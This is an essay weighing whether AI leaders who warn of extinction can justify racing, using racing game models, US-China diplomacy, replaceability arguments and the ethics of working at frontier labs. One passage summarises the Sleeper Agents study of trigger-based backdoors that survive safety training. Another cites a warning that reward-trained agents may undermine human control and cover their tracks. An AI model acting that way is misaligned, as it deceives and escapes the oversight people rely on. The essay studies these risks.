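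The model supports asking for a common rule, since an agreement could move all the teams to a safer outcome that none would choose alone. However, it cannot settle whether people who fear extinction should race. Armstrong and colleagues gave disaster a value of 0 and capped enmity at 1, so a disaster in the model is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. This may suit a company concerned only with its market, but someone who expects a disaster to kill his family has far more to lose than the prize.

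### When catastrophe costs more than losing

A smaller game shows what changes when the loss from a catastrophe can vary. Two companies each choose once between racing and going slow. If only one races, it wins a prize of 100 and the other gets nothing. If both make the same choice, each gets 50. They receive these amounts only if no catastrophe occurs. If one does occur, each company loses L, whichever of them caused it. The probability of catastrophe is 5% if both go slow, 15% if one races and 20% if both race. The numbers are invented, and only the pattern they produce matters.

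Let L be 200. If both companies go slow, each expects 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 200 = 37.5. If only one races, it expects 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 200 = 55. Its slower rival gets no prize but shares the risk, so it expects −0.15 × 200 = −30. If both race, each expects 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 = 0.

| One company's expected payoff (L = 200) | Rival goes slow | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It goes slow | 37.5 | −30 |
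| It races | 55 | 0 |

Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, by 17.5 if the rival goes slow and by 30 if it races. So both race and get 0, though each would get 37.5 if both went slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company gains from a rule that forces both to go slow, but each would break an unenforced promise to do so. An executive in this position can race and sincerely lobby for the rule at the same time.

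Against a slow rival, racing raises his expected prize by 37.5, from 47.5 to 85, but adds ten percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile only while a tenth of L is less than 37.5, or L is below 375. Against a racing rival, racing raises his expected prize from 0 to 40 and adds only five points of risk, so it is worthwhile until L reaches 800.

Between 375 and 800, each company would go slow if it were sure that the other would. Going slow and racing are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether the companies trust each other. They need a way to check on each other more than they need a law with penalties. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, seems to have had something like this in mind when he signed the July letter, because he wanted laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. Competition law may limit what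 the companies can agree to, but a company with values in this range can't claim that only compulsion would stop it from racing.

If the harm from a catastrophe is above 800, each company should go slow whatever the other does. That threshold is only eight times the value of winning the whole market, and anyone who takes extinction seriously must think it worse than that. So in this game the race defence fails for its most sincere users, who say catastrophe would be the worst thing that could happen, and works best for people who are only moderately worried about it.

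A company and its chief executive may also value a catastrophe differently. In commercial terms, a company can lose no more than everything it owns, so its L may be close to the size of the prize, which would make racing the profitable choice. The executive can lose his life and his children's. He could sincerely want the state to restrain a business that shareholders expect him to run for profit. But he uses his own valuation when he warns of extinction, so he cannot use the company's to explain why he races.

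More detailed recent models reach much the same result. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe for the winner, or pause. It changes the assumption of Armstrong and colleagues that matters most here by allowing the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, its formulas put the thresholds at about 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of a safe win, compared with 3.75 and 8 in the game above. If the states are less certain who would win a sprint, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

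Roussel and colleagues also considered a race in which one state is ahead. The leader has more reason to pause, because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard may think it can win only by cutting corners. The leader may then pause while the laggard races, an outcome they call subversion. They think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and they cite polls, open letters and new government safety institutes. This evidence is weaker than their mathematics, since a government can set up an institute and still care more about winning. Two of the team are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

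An experiment gives some support to their worry about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Falling behind pushed participants towards the unsafe option. But the data did not support the preregistered comparison between levels of risk, so real players may respond less closely to the size of the danger than the models assume.

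Real companies watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The further the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, the more likely a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The model compares two simple strategies, racing flat out and pacing, which means holding back as safety catches up. The firms race when the danger is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either strategy can persist in between. Profit-seeking firms could therefore sometimes slow down without government involvement. This result includes only lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms cared at all about the harm to everyone else.

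They also found that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the older model in the table above, knowing more made the race more dangerous, but the teams in that model choose once and cannot respond to what they later see. A company has a reason to hurry when it learns that a rival is close behind, but it also has a reason not to start racing if it knows the rival would notice and respond. This deterrent matters more for anyone asking for a pacing agreement, because an agreement that nobody can check is nearly useless.

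### When one more racer adds little risk

The thresholds also depend on how much danger each company adds. Suppose a sole racer already brings the probability of catastrophe to 19.5%, and a second raises it only to 20%. Going slow against a racing rival then gives up an expected prize of 40 to remove half a percentage point of risk, and the upper threshold rises from 800 to 8,000. Even someone who greatly fears the catastrophe could conclude that he might as well race. But the lower threshold falls from 375 to about 228, because a company that breaks a mutual promise now adds 14.5 points of risk by itself. Restraint is therefore nearly pointless alone but well worth keeping as part of an agreement, so this version of the game best fits someone who races and calls for coordination.

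*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case of this idea, in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of each state's decision about whether to move first. States can therefore race even when they expect to lose by it. This result depends on the danger being the same whoever moves. If a participant's restraint noticeably lowers the total risk, the catastrophe no longer cancels out.

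How much one company's restraint would achieve is thus a question of fact, and Gan (2026) makes the most detailed attempt to answer it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan modelled three laboratories that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capabilities research. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule on the share of computing power used for capabilities research, the period lasts 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partly, and the risk falls much less.

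This supports the main claim of the defence, that a common rule does far more than one company's restraint. It gives less support to the stronger claim that one company's restraint does nothing, because the rivals in the baseline slow down somewhat. The numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. The result that competition drives most of the racing depends partly on that choice. With a starting risk of 25%, competition explains less of the racing, though still a large part.

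Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties or limit on speed. It may make development safer, but each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster. Executives who say the race prevents them from slowing down therefore cannot cite the accord as the restraint they were asking for.

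A company's place in the race matters too. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger depends only on the more capable of two firms. If so, a follower adds no danger until it overtakes the leader, whereas the leader could reduce the danger by pausing, at least until its rival caught up. So a company with an average model can fairly claim to be just one more racer, but the company with the best model hardly can, and frontier companies often announce that theirs is the best.

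### Would a worse rival win?

A developer who fears extinction can also argue that losing to a rival would be terrible. The game can include this if the 50 that each company gets when both choose alike represents an even chance of the whole prize, and a company loses V if its rival wins. A company that goes slow while its rival races then has an 85% chance of losing V, compared with 40% if both race. This raises the upper threshold for L from 800 to 800 + 9V. If the rival's victory is at least a ninth as bad as the catastrophe, racing is the better reply to a racing rival however large L is. If V is more than roughly a fifth of L, a company would race even against a slow rival, and only a rule with real penalties could hold it back.

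Few people would think that a victory for Google over Anthropic, or the reverse, meets the bar of being a ninth as bad as the death of everyone. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might meet it, which is why people making this argument so often turn from commercial rivals to China.

Anthropic argues that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in developing AI, because whoever leads can shape the rules that govern it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the United States and the world. Similar fears shaped American policy well before the current debate. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how an early concern about misuse of AI in general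 narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022, and led to the sweeping export controls of October 2022.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the assumptions this argument needs. AGI, meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking, must be feasible soon. Sole control of it must give a strategic advantage decisive enough to dominate the world. It must matter greatly who gains that advantage, and some other country must be racing or likely to race. If all this is true, each country seems to be in a prisoner's dilemma.

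Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt two of these beliefs. A slightly better model might not give its owner dominance, which could require a very large lead. Such a lead would be hard to get because spies can steal models and a state about to lose could sabotage its rival's data centres. A rival also might not race, and is more likely to if the other country does. They add that winning would not end the danger, since the winner could still misuse AI or set off a war. These are good reasons for doubt, but they don't remove the dilemma altogether. When they lower the payoff from mutual racing to reflect its risks, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. Their case against racing depends on the doubts about victory and on the chance of influencing the rival.

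That chance shrinks once a race is under way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would leave less time for alignment, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. Officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seemed unacceptable. People who cite China as the reason to race could therefore help create the rivalry they describe.

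The China argument also creates a problem for the request for regulation. If China would overtake America because one American company slowed down, it would surely do so if a law slowed them all. An executive who uses China to excuse his own speed must, to be consistent, ask for a slowdown short enough for America to keep its lead, or for one that China joins.

Amodei proposes restraining AI development in three steps. First, Anthropic would let embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, check its safety practices. It committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei also wants to keep the restrictions on selling advanced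 chips to China, which would help American companies keep their lead while they slow down.

It is uncertain whether the American lead is long enough to allow a slowdown. Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. In September Trump said the lead was at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that some people say two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If the lead is two years, a two-year slowdown would use up all of it. The common rule in Gan's model would add 51 months, far longer than any lead claimed in Washington. Other estimates differ because they measure different things. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China's home-grown chips were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.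 But The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) notes that Chinese models are by some measures just as capable as American ones.

The reactions to Amodei's essay give some evidence of how the Chinese and American governments would respond to a proposal for restraint. China's state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and then on 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The same day, Trump called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States.

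Beijing's response does not confirm that neither side would slow down, because the essay it was answering asked for both its cooperation and continued limits on its chips. Beijing could have rejected the chip limits without having decided about cooperation. The Korea Times also reports that Chen Yixin, a top Chinese security official, had just warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten the country's political security and critical infrastructure. He had foreign adversaries in mind, so the threat he described is a reason for China to want its own AI as well as controls.

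When Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, he was more open to limits on AI than Donald Trump was. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* quotes Xi as saying that both countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". This commits China to very little, but Trump refused to go even that far in public. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", although the two governments did agree on a channel for AI-related incidents. Roussel and colleagues would expect a front-runner that fears catastrophe to be more willing to pause than a laggard. Trump instead treated the American lead as a reason not to slow down, which suggests that he then thought the danger was small compared with the prize.

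By November the Trump administration's position had changed. On the 10th, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump announced on 20 November that they would set up "joint guardrails", and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when talks on them would start. Four days before the announcement, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

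This doesn't test the premise that China would keep racing if America slowed down, because nobody has yet offered China a verified slowdown on both sides. But it does weaken the common assumption that Beijing would refuse to discuss one. In September, the firmer public refusal came from Washington, where American companies have far more influence than in Beijing.

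## Does working on advanced AI lower the risk or raise it?

In most models of an AI race, an additional competitor increases the danger. Many people at frontier companies believe they are exceptions and that their presence makes catastrophe less likely. If they are right, they can defend their work without relying only on the existence of a race, because helping to build AI in a way that reduces the danger is consistent with warning about it.

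In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the view that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks a company that did these things well could lower the risk from the entire industry, compared with a world without that company. He calls this strategy the race to the top, in which a company succeeds commercially with safer practices so that competitors copy them.

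The claim that working on advanced AI lowers the risk depends on three beliefs: that others would build the technology anyway, that making it safe requires work on the most capable models, and that a leading company can influence its rivals and lawmakers. Even if all three are true, the work could still do more harm than good.

### Adding and subtracting risk

Whether it does depends on a subtraction:

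net change in risk = risk added by acceleration − risk removed by safety work and influence

Acceleration adds risk because it leaves less time to solve alignment before AI becomes dangerous. Suppose a company adds 3 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe this way and removes 2 in other ways. Its work then raises the probability by 1 point overall. Amodei accepts that acceleration adds some risk, since he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Gan's model also suggests this, because rivals in it slow down somewhat when one laboratory does. But nobody has measured how much risk a company adds or removes. If each amount could be anywhere from 1 to 4 points, the net effect could be anything from 3 points of harm to 3 points of benefit.

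Estimates of both the harm and the benefit should include only what would not have happened otherwise. If a company's research on capabilities carries 10 points of risk, but rivals would have done 7 points' worth of it anyway, the company has added 3. This is the replaceability argument, and it applies to safety work too. A researcher who says that competitors would have trained the model without him should also ask whether they would have found his safety technique without him. Discounting the harm while counting the benefit in full can be justified if careful researchers are scarcer than capable ones, but that needs an argument.

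The answer also depends on what people would have done instead. Carlsmith, a philosopher, explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) why he took a job helping to write the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave. He gives advanced AI a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, but he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds that this thought experiment must include what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If they would be doing the same work at OpenAI, founding Anthropic may have changed little. If they would be campaigning for a treaty or studying alignment at universities, founding it had a larger downside than it seems. Carlsmith thinks the company is good for the world in expectation, but is less sure than he would like to be.

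### Would someone else have built it?

Anthropic used the replaceability argument in February 2026, The Korea Times reported. It said that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate and make the industry less safe overall. The best evidence on whether such claims are true predates Anthropic.

Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. In January 2020, he and several other future founders of Anthropic published "scaling laws", which describe how a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). GPT-3 followed that year with 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model of its type. Some colleagues had wanted to scale up more gradually, but Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible and hold back the release, so that careful people would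 have time to make the models safe before reckless competitors caught up. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, sooner than he had intended.

Some critics in the AI safety movement describe Anthropic's founders as moderate accelerationists. They argue that scaling up GPT, and then starting a company that competed on capabilities, each brought dangerous AI closer by more than any later safety work could make up for. They also deny that anyone else was about to do the same. Google had invented the transformer, the design these models use, but its executives would not commit to one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's leaders were not interested either, and Chinese technology companies treated large language models as one line of research among several. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a history of OpenAI, concluded that no other company or investor was ready to spend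 the sums required before ChatGPT. On this evidence, the claim that someone else would have done it was false in 2019, or true only with a delay of some years.

One reply is that the future founders of Anthropic did not act alone. Alec Radford had developed GPT-1, Ilya Sutskever directed much of the scaling and Altman wanted the biggest model possible, so OpenAI would probably have continued without Amodei, though perhaps more slowly. This reduces the founders' share of the blame but does not remove it. Carlsmith, who defends working at Anthropic, accepts that its researchers played "a meaningful role in accelerating capabilities" and cites Amodei's work on the early GPT models as an example.

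Another reply is that an early start was safer. If developers had held back while chips kept improving, someone could later have scaled up suddenly, leaving little time to adapt. People in the field call this a hardware overhang. Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, came to think the effect was real. He guessed that reducing the overhang did more good than all the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. But buying chips also leads manufacturers to make more. Microsoft built data centres for OpenAI, and Nvidia expanded production to meet the demand, so early scaling did not just use up idle hardware.

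The critics have the stronger argument about GPT-3, but that does not make them right about today. If Anthropic closed now, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies would carry on. The replaceability argument has become more true over time, partly because people acted on it when it was false. This is awkward for Anthropic's founders, who helped create the competitors they now cite, but less so for an engineer deciding in 2026 whether to join the company.

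### Does safety research need frontier models?

Some faults appear only in highly capable models, and only the developer can examine such a model before release and change how it is trained. At Anthropic, for example, Evan Hubinger set up a team in 2024 to try to prove that the company's own safety techniques don't work, according to Exame's *Ele foi contratado para achar falhas no Claude* (2026). In the team's best-known study, *Sleeper Agents*, researchers trained models to behave well until they met a trigger and then misbehave. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models, so someone who had tested only small ones might have been falsely reassured.

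This is a strong argument for giving safety researchers access to the largest models, but a weaker argument for building larger ones. A law could require companies to admit outside researchers, and Anthropic already admits embedded evaluators. The research also has not removed the main danger. Anthropic has done this research for more than five years, and Hubinger still says the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

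Carlsmith lists other useful things a frontier company can do, such as showing the public alarming behaviour in its models, setting good norms for the industry and advocating the right kinds of regulation and pauses. But he is wary of any justification that relies on Anthropic doing these things when they would cripple it commercially. His caution matters because stopping at the right moment would be the most valuable thing a company could do and would also cost the company the most money.

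Safety research can speed up AI. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published a way of teaching an AI system goals that are hard to write down as a formula. People watch pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices and rewards the system for behaviour that people are likely to prefer. The system learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. The researchers hoped the method would help with alignment, and Amodei wanted to try it on language models because people could discuss human values with them. This was one of his reasons for making the models larger. OpenAI later used training from human feedback to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, which made ChatGPT and its commercial rivals possible.

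The critics who call Anthropic's founders accelerationists say that training on human feedback made models safer only on the surface, and that customers and regulators would have pushed any company into similar training. But if others would have developed the method anyway, its inventors can't have accelerated commercial chatbots very much. The critics would have to make a narrower claim, that the method arrived early and the head start helped product developers more than alignment researchers. This is plausible, since chatbots drew huge investment within months, whereas nobody has aligned a superintelligence. Training on human feedback is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by pursuing rewards. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, warns that training AI agents to maximize reward may lead them to undermine human control and cover their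 tracks.

University researchers face the same problem, in one way more acutely, because an academic who publishes everything gives it to careful and careless developers alike. Anthropic, by contrast, said in 2023 that it generally did not publish its work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. But other companies can use safety research only if it is shared. Carlsmith thinks parts of the safety community have been too cautious about research that might advance capabilities as a side effect, though he sees arguments on both sides. One rough test is whether a result has commercial value. A technique that makes models do what they are told is worth billions, while evidence that a model deceives its testers is hard to sell, so a researcher who works on that kind of problem has the better claim to be reducing risk.

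### Can one company pull the others up?

The race to the top depends on rivals copying good practice. Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates, and that he has seen something similar with customers and the media.

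This claim comes from an interested party, but the mechanism is believable. Coxon himself moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn’t the Only One* (2026). His case also shows the drawback, because the reputation that put pressure on OpenAI brought Anthropic a researcher whose job was to make its models more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism in general but thinks it could mislead companies. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever practice they think it values, and the companies they turn down would then overestimate how much that practice matters to recruits.

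There is some public evidence that other companies have copied Anthropic's safety measures. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon released their own policies. But the British government had asked leading companies for such policies before its AI Safety Summit that autumn, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause. More recently, Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and the White House accord recommended similar steps across the industry 17 days later. The order of events fits Amodei's theory, but it does not show that Anthropic's commitment led to the accord.

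Mowshowitz makes two more serious objections. One is that Anthropic conflates the race to superintelligence with the race to lead on safety. By racing to superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, it induces others to race to superintelligence too. Amodei admits the tension. He writes that a company in the lead has more power to get others to improve, but concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. The dispute is therefore about how much extra influence the lead provides. Suppose that a company in second place adds 1 point of risk and removes 2, while in first place it would add 3 and remove 3. Taking the lead would increase its influence but reduce its net benefit to zero. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. He does not estimate what the lead itself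 adds. In his favour, no company can steer precisely for second place, and one that fell far behind might lose the staff and money its influence depends on.

Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's "top" is still far too low. If the best practice in the industry would lead to catastrophe anyway, the world gains little when everyone adopts it. How much it gains depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks very small, so he places a high value on each improvement that spreads. Someone who thinks present methods cannot work on superintelligence will value almost nothing except time, and the race reduces the time available.

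### The chemist and the physicist

Showing that work on advanced AI lowers the overall risk would not settle the question for everyone, because people also care about what they themselves do. The philosopher Bernard Williams devised a case about this in 1973, described in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children who are suffering because his wife has to work. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to a rival without his scruples, who would pursue the research more zealously.

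Utilitarians, who judge actions by their total consequences, would have to tell George to accept. Williams thought this was the wrong way to decide. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) divides his criticism into two parts. The first is that utilitarianism makes George responsible for too much, including what his rival does. The second, to which Williams gave more weight, is that utilitarianism is incompatible with integrity. George's opposition to such weapons is part of who he is, and utilitarians ask him to set it aside as soon as someone else's plans change which choice has the best consequences.

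AI researchers often reason as George's older colleague does, but few of them are in George's position. He would do good only by working less zealously than his rival, whereas frontier companies expect their staff to work as fast as they can. George would also fill the only vacancy, but a conscientious engineer who takes a job at Anthropic does not keep a reckless one out of the industry. The reckless one can go to another company, so both work on AI and the total effort grows. But refusing on grounds of integrity is harder to defend when everyone's life is at stake. If George could cut the risk of extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point by taking the job, refusing it would mean eight million more deaths in expectation.

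Carlsmith thinks that some people do good at institutions that do harm overall, and that it is morally permissible for them to work there. But he writes in a footnote that, as a first approximation, employees should expect to strengthen whatever effect their institution has, good or bad, and need specific reasons to think their own work is different. One reader commented that his essay made a full case against working at Anthropic before concluding the opposite, and that it ignored the obvious option of working for an international treaty. The second objection is fair, because a job that does some good may still be worse than another job. Carlsmith acknowledged that he might do more valuable work elsewhere, but chose not to explain his thinking on this.

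The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a real version of the problem. He joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. In *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), he wrote that he had convinced himself that only a threat of retaliation could stop the Germans from using it. *Joseph Rotblat* quotes his recollection that, once there, he was very unhappy about the work but could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project long before, and he resigned. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

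Rotblat worked on the bomb only because a rival might build one first, and he left when that reason no longer held. His colleagues continued, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan the following August. People can therefore be wrong for years in believing that a worse party will get there first, and a project can continue after that belief is gone. AI developers can correctly reply that their rivals have not given up, but Rotblat's example suggests that they should say in advance what would make them leave.

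Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But outsiders cannot observe a belief, and the people who would have to change their minds have a great deal of money and reputation at stake. The promise would be more credible if it were tied to a test result or a date. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the AI race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would do so against "all the commercial and institutional momentum to the contrary". He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and to see his Anthropic shares lose their value.

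### Leaving, staying and joining

Hinton did not leave Google in protest at its conduct. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he called the company a "proper steward" of the technology. He consoled himself for his life's work with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. The article's headline said he regretted the work, but he later told Lazarus of The Spectator, "I don't really have regrets." His excuse is weaker for a pioneer than for an ordinary employee, because few people could have taken his place. A better excuse is that until shortly before he left, he thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, so he did not do most of his work in the belief that it was dangerous.

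Hinton's departure hardly slowed Google, but it let him call for measures that would cost the company money. In the Nobel Prize interview *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), given just after he heard he had won, he said governments could force big companies to spend much more on safety research.

Bengio had no company to leave, so he moved his research towards safety. His non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. He largely avoids the charge of accelerating AI, but he has far less computing power than a frontier company and no say in what such companies release. If his approach works, he will still have to persuade companies to adopt it or governments to require it.

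Coxon, a pretraining researcher at Anthropic, had the most replaceable job of the five people compared here, so his resignation mattered because of the attention it drew. The post got more than 115 million views, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. That same week Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for fellow senators on the dangers of AI, as Axios reported. Coxon probably influenced the public more in a few days than he would have in years of work at the company, but people listened because he had worked there, and he can't get that attention again by resigning a second time.

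Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces his appeal to his former colleagues, in which he asks whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. He did not tell them to follow him, and researchers can call for different conditions without resigning. He thought that trying to solve alignment at speed would require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". This puts the burden of proof on those who race. The replaceability argument does not meet that burden, because it shows at most that one person's refusal would change little, not that a joint refusal would fail.

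Hubinger in effect called for different conditions when he publicly endorsed Coxon's warning and kept his job. He did not say in his reply why he was staying. He has a better case for staying than most of his colleagues, because he looks for failures in Anthropic's safety methods and a successor might look less hard. Carlsmith names him as someone whose presence at the company seems to do good. The main drawback is that a respected critic on the staff makes the company look more trustworthy, though Hubinger's candour limits this.

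Christiano made the opposite move to Coxon in the same week, announcing on 9 September that he was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit and its Safety and Security Committee. In a footnote to his statement, he put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed the company could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He argued that developers could do a lot on their own by slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about the risks, but that an acceptable level of safety would need international coordination.

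A director who oversees safety does little to speed up research, so the first term in Christiano's sum is small. The second depends on whether OpenAI listens to him. Raj (2026), in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, notes that he is only a non-voting observer on the board of the commercial arm. If the company ignores him, his appointment could mainly lend it his reputation. He tried to prevent this by writing that joining was not an endorsement, and that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He did not say what results would lead him to resign.

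## Are the warnings sincere, and do they distract from present harms?

The defences of racing and of working at a frontier company assume that the people who offer them believe their own warnings. Many critics doubt it. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, called the May 2023 extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the companies were bluffing, like someone who shouts "hold me back!"

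### The marketing charge

Anyone who warns that a product could end civilisation is also claiming that it is extraordinarily powerful. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes this argument about "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of AI that Amodei published in January 2026, and calls the essay "a pitch deck too". The claim that no technology has ever mattered more is a warning, but it is also what investors hope to hear. Anthropic sets itself apart from its competitors by describing itself as the responsible company, and its references to China can make buying its shares feel patriotic. Seventeen days after the essay came out, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

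By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public while their chief executives were saying that their best models were dangerous enough to need regulation. In Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, said the calls for caution seemed meant to please investors before the listings and the midterm elections. "It's genius and they're all going to make a lot of money," he said. He argued that if the largest companies looked like the safest bet, they would attract money and computing power that might otherwise go to smaller competitors.

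Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the agency that talk of existential risk also draws attention away from existing dangers. Her example was military AI, which is "already used to kill people". The agency also cited mass surveillance, the environmental effects of data centres and recent hacking incidents. All four are more awkward for an AI company to discuss than a possible future catastrophe.

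The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Investors take longer than 17 days to arrange a $30 billion round, so the essay could have helped only at the end. AI companies also raise money so often that almost anything their executives publish will come out shortly before a deal. And Amodei kept warning after Anthropic's listing in November, when he published his second essay on pacing. That later essay counts only a little against the charge, because a listed company still benefits from a high share price.

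### What the charge predicts

If the warnings are advertising, we would expect people to start giving them when they have something to sell, and to sound more frightened in public than in private. We would also expect people with nothing to sell to be calmer.

Several of the best-known warnings predate the companies' products. In a 2011 interview, a year after co-founding DeepMind, Shane Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. When asked how likely human-level AI was to lead to extinction, he said maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. DeepMind had nothing on the market at the time, and Google did not buy it until 2014. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

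Neither man had a product to sell when he gave these early warnings, but both could have wanted to impress investors. A start-up with no product still has to sell its idea, and some potential investors were already worried about superintelligence. Peter Thiel, an early backer of DeepMind, also funded the institute that became MIRI.

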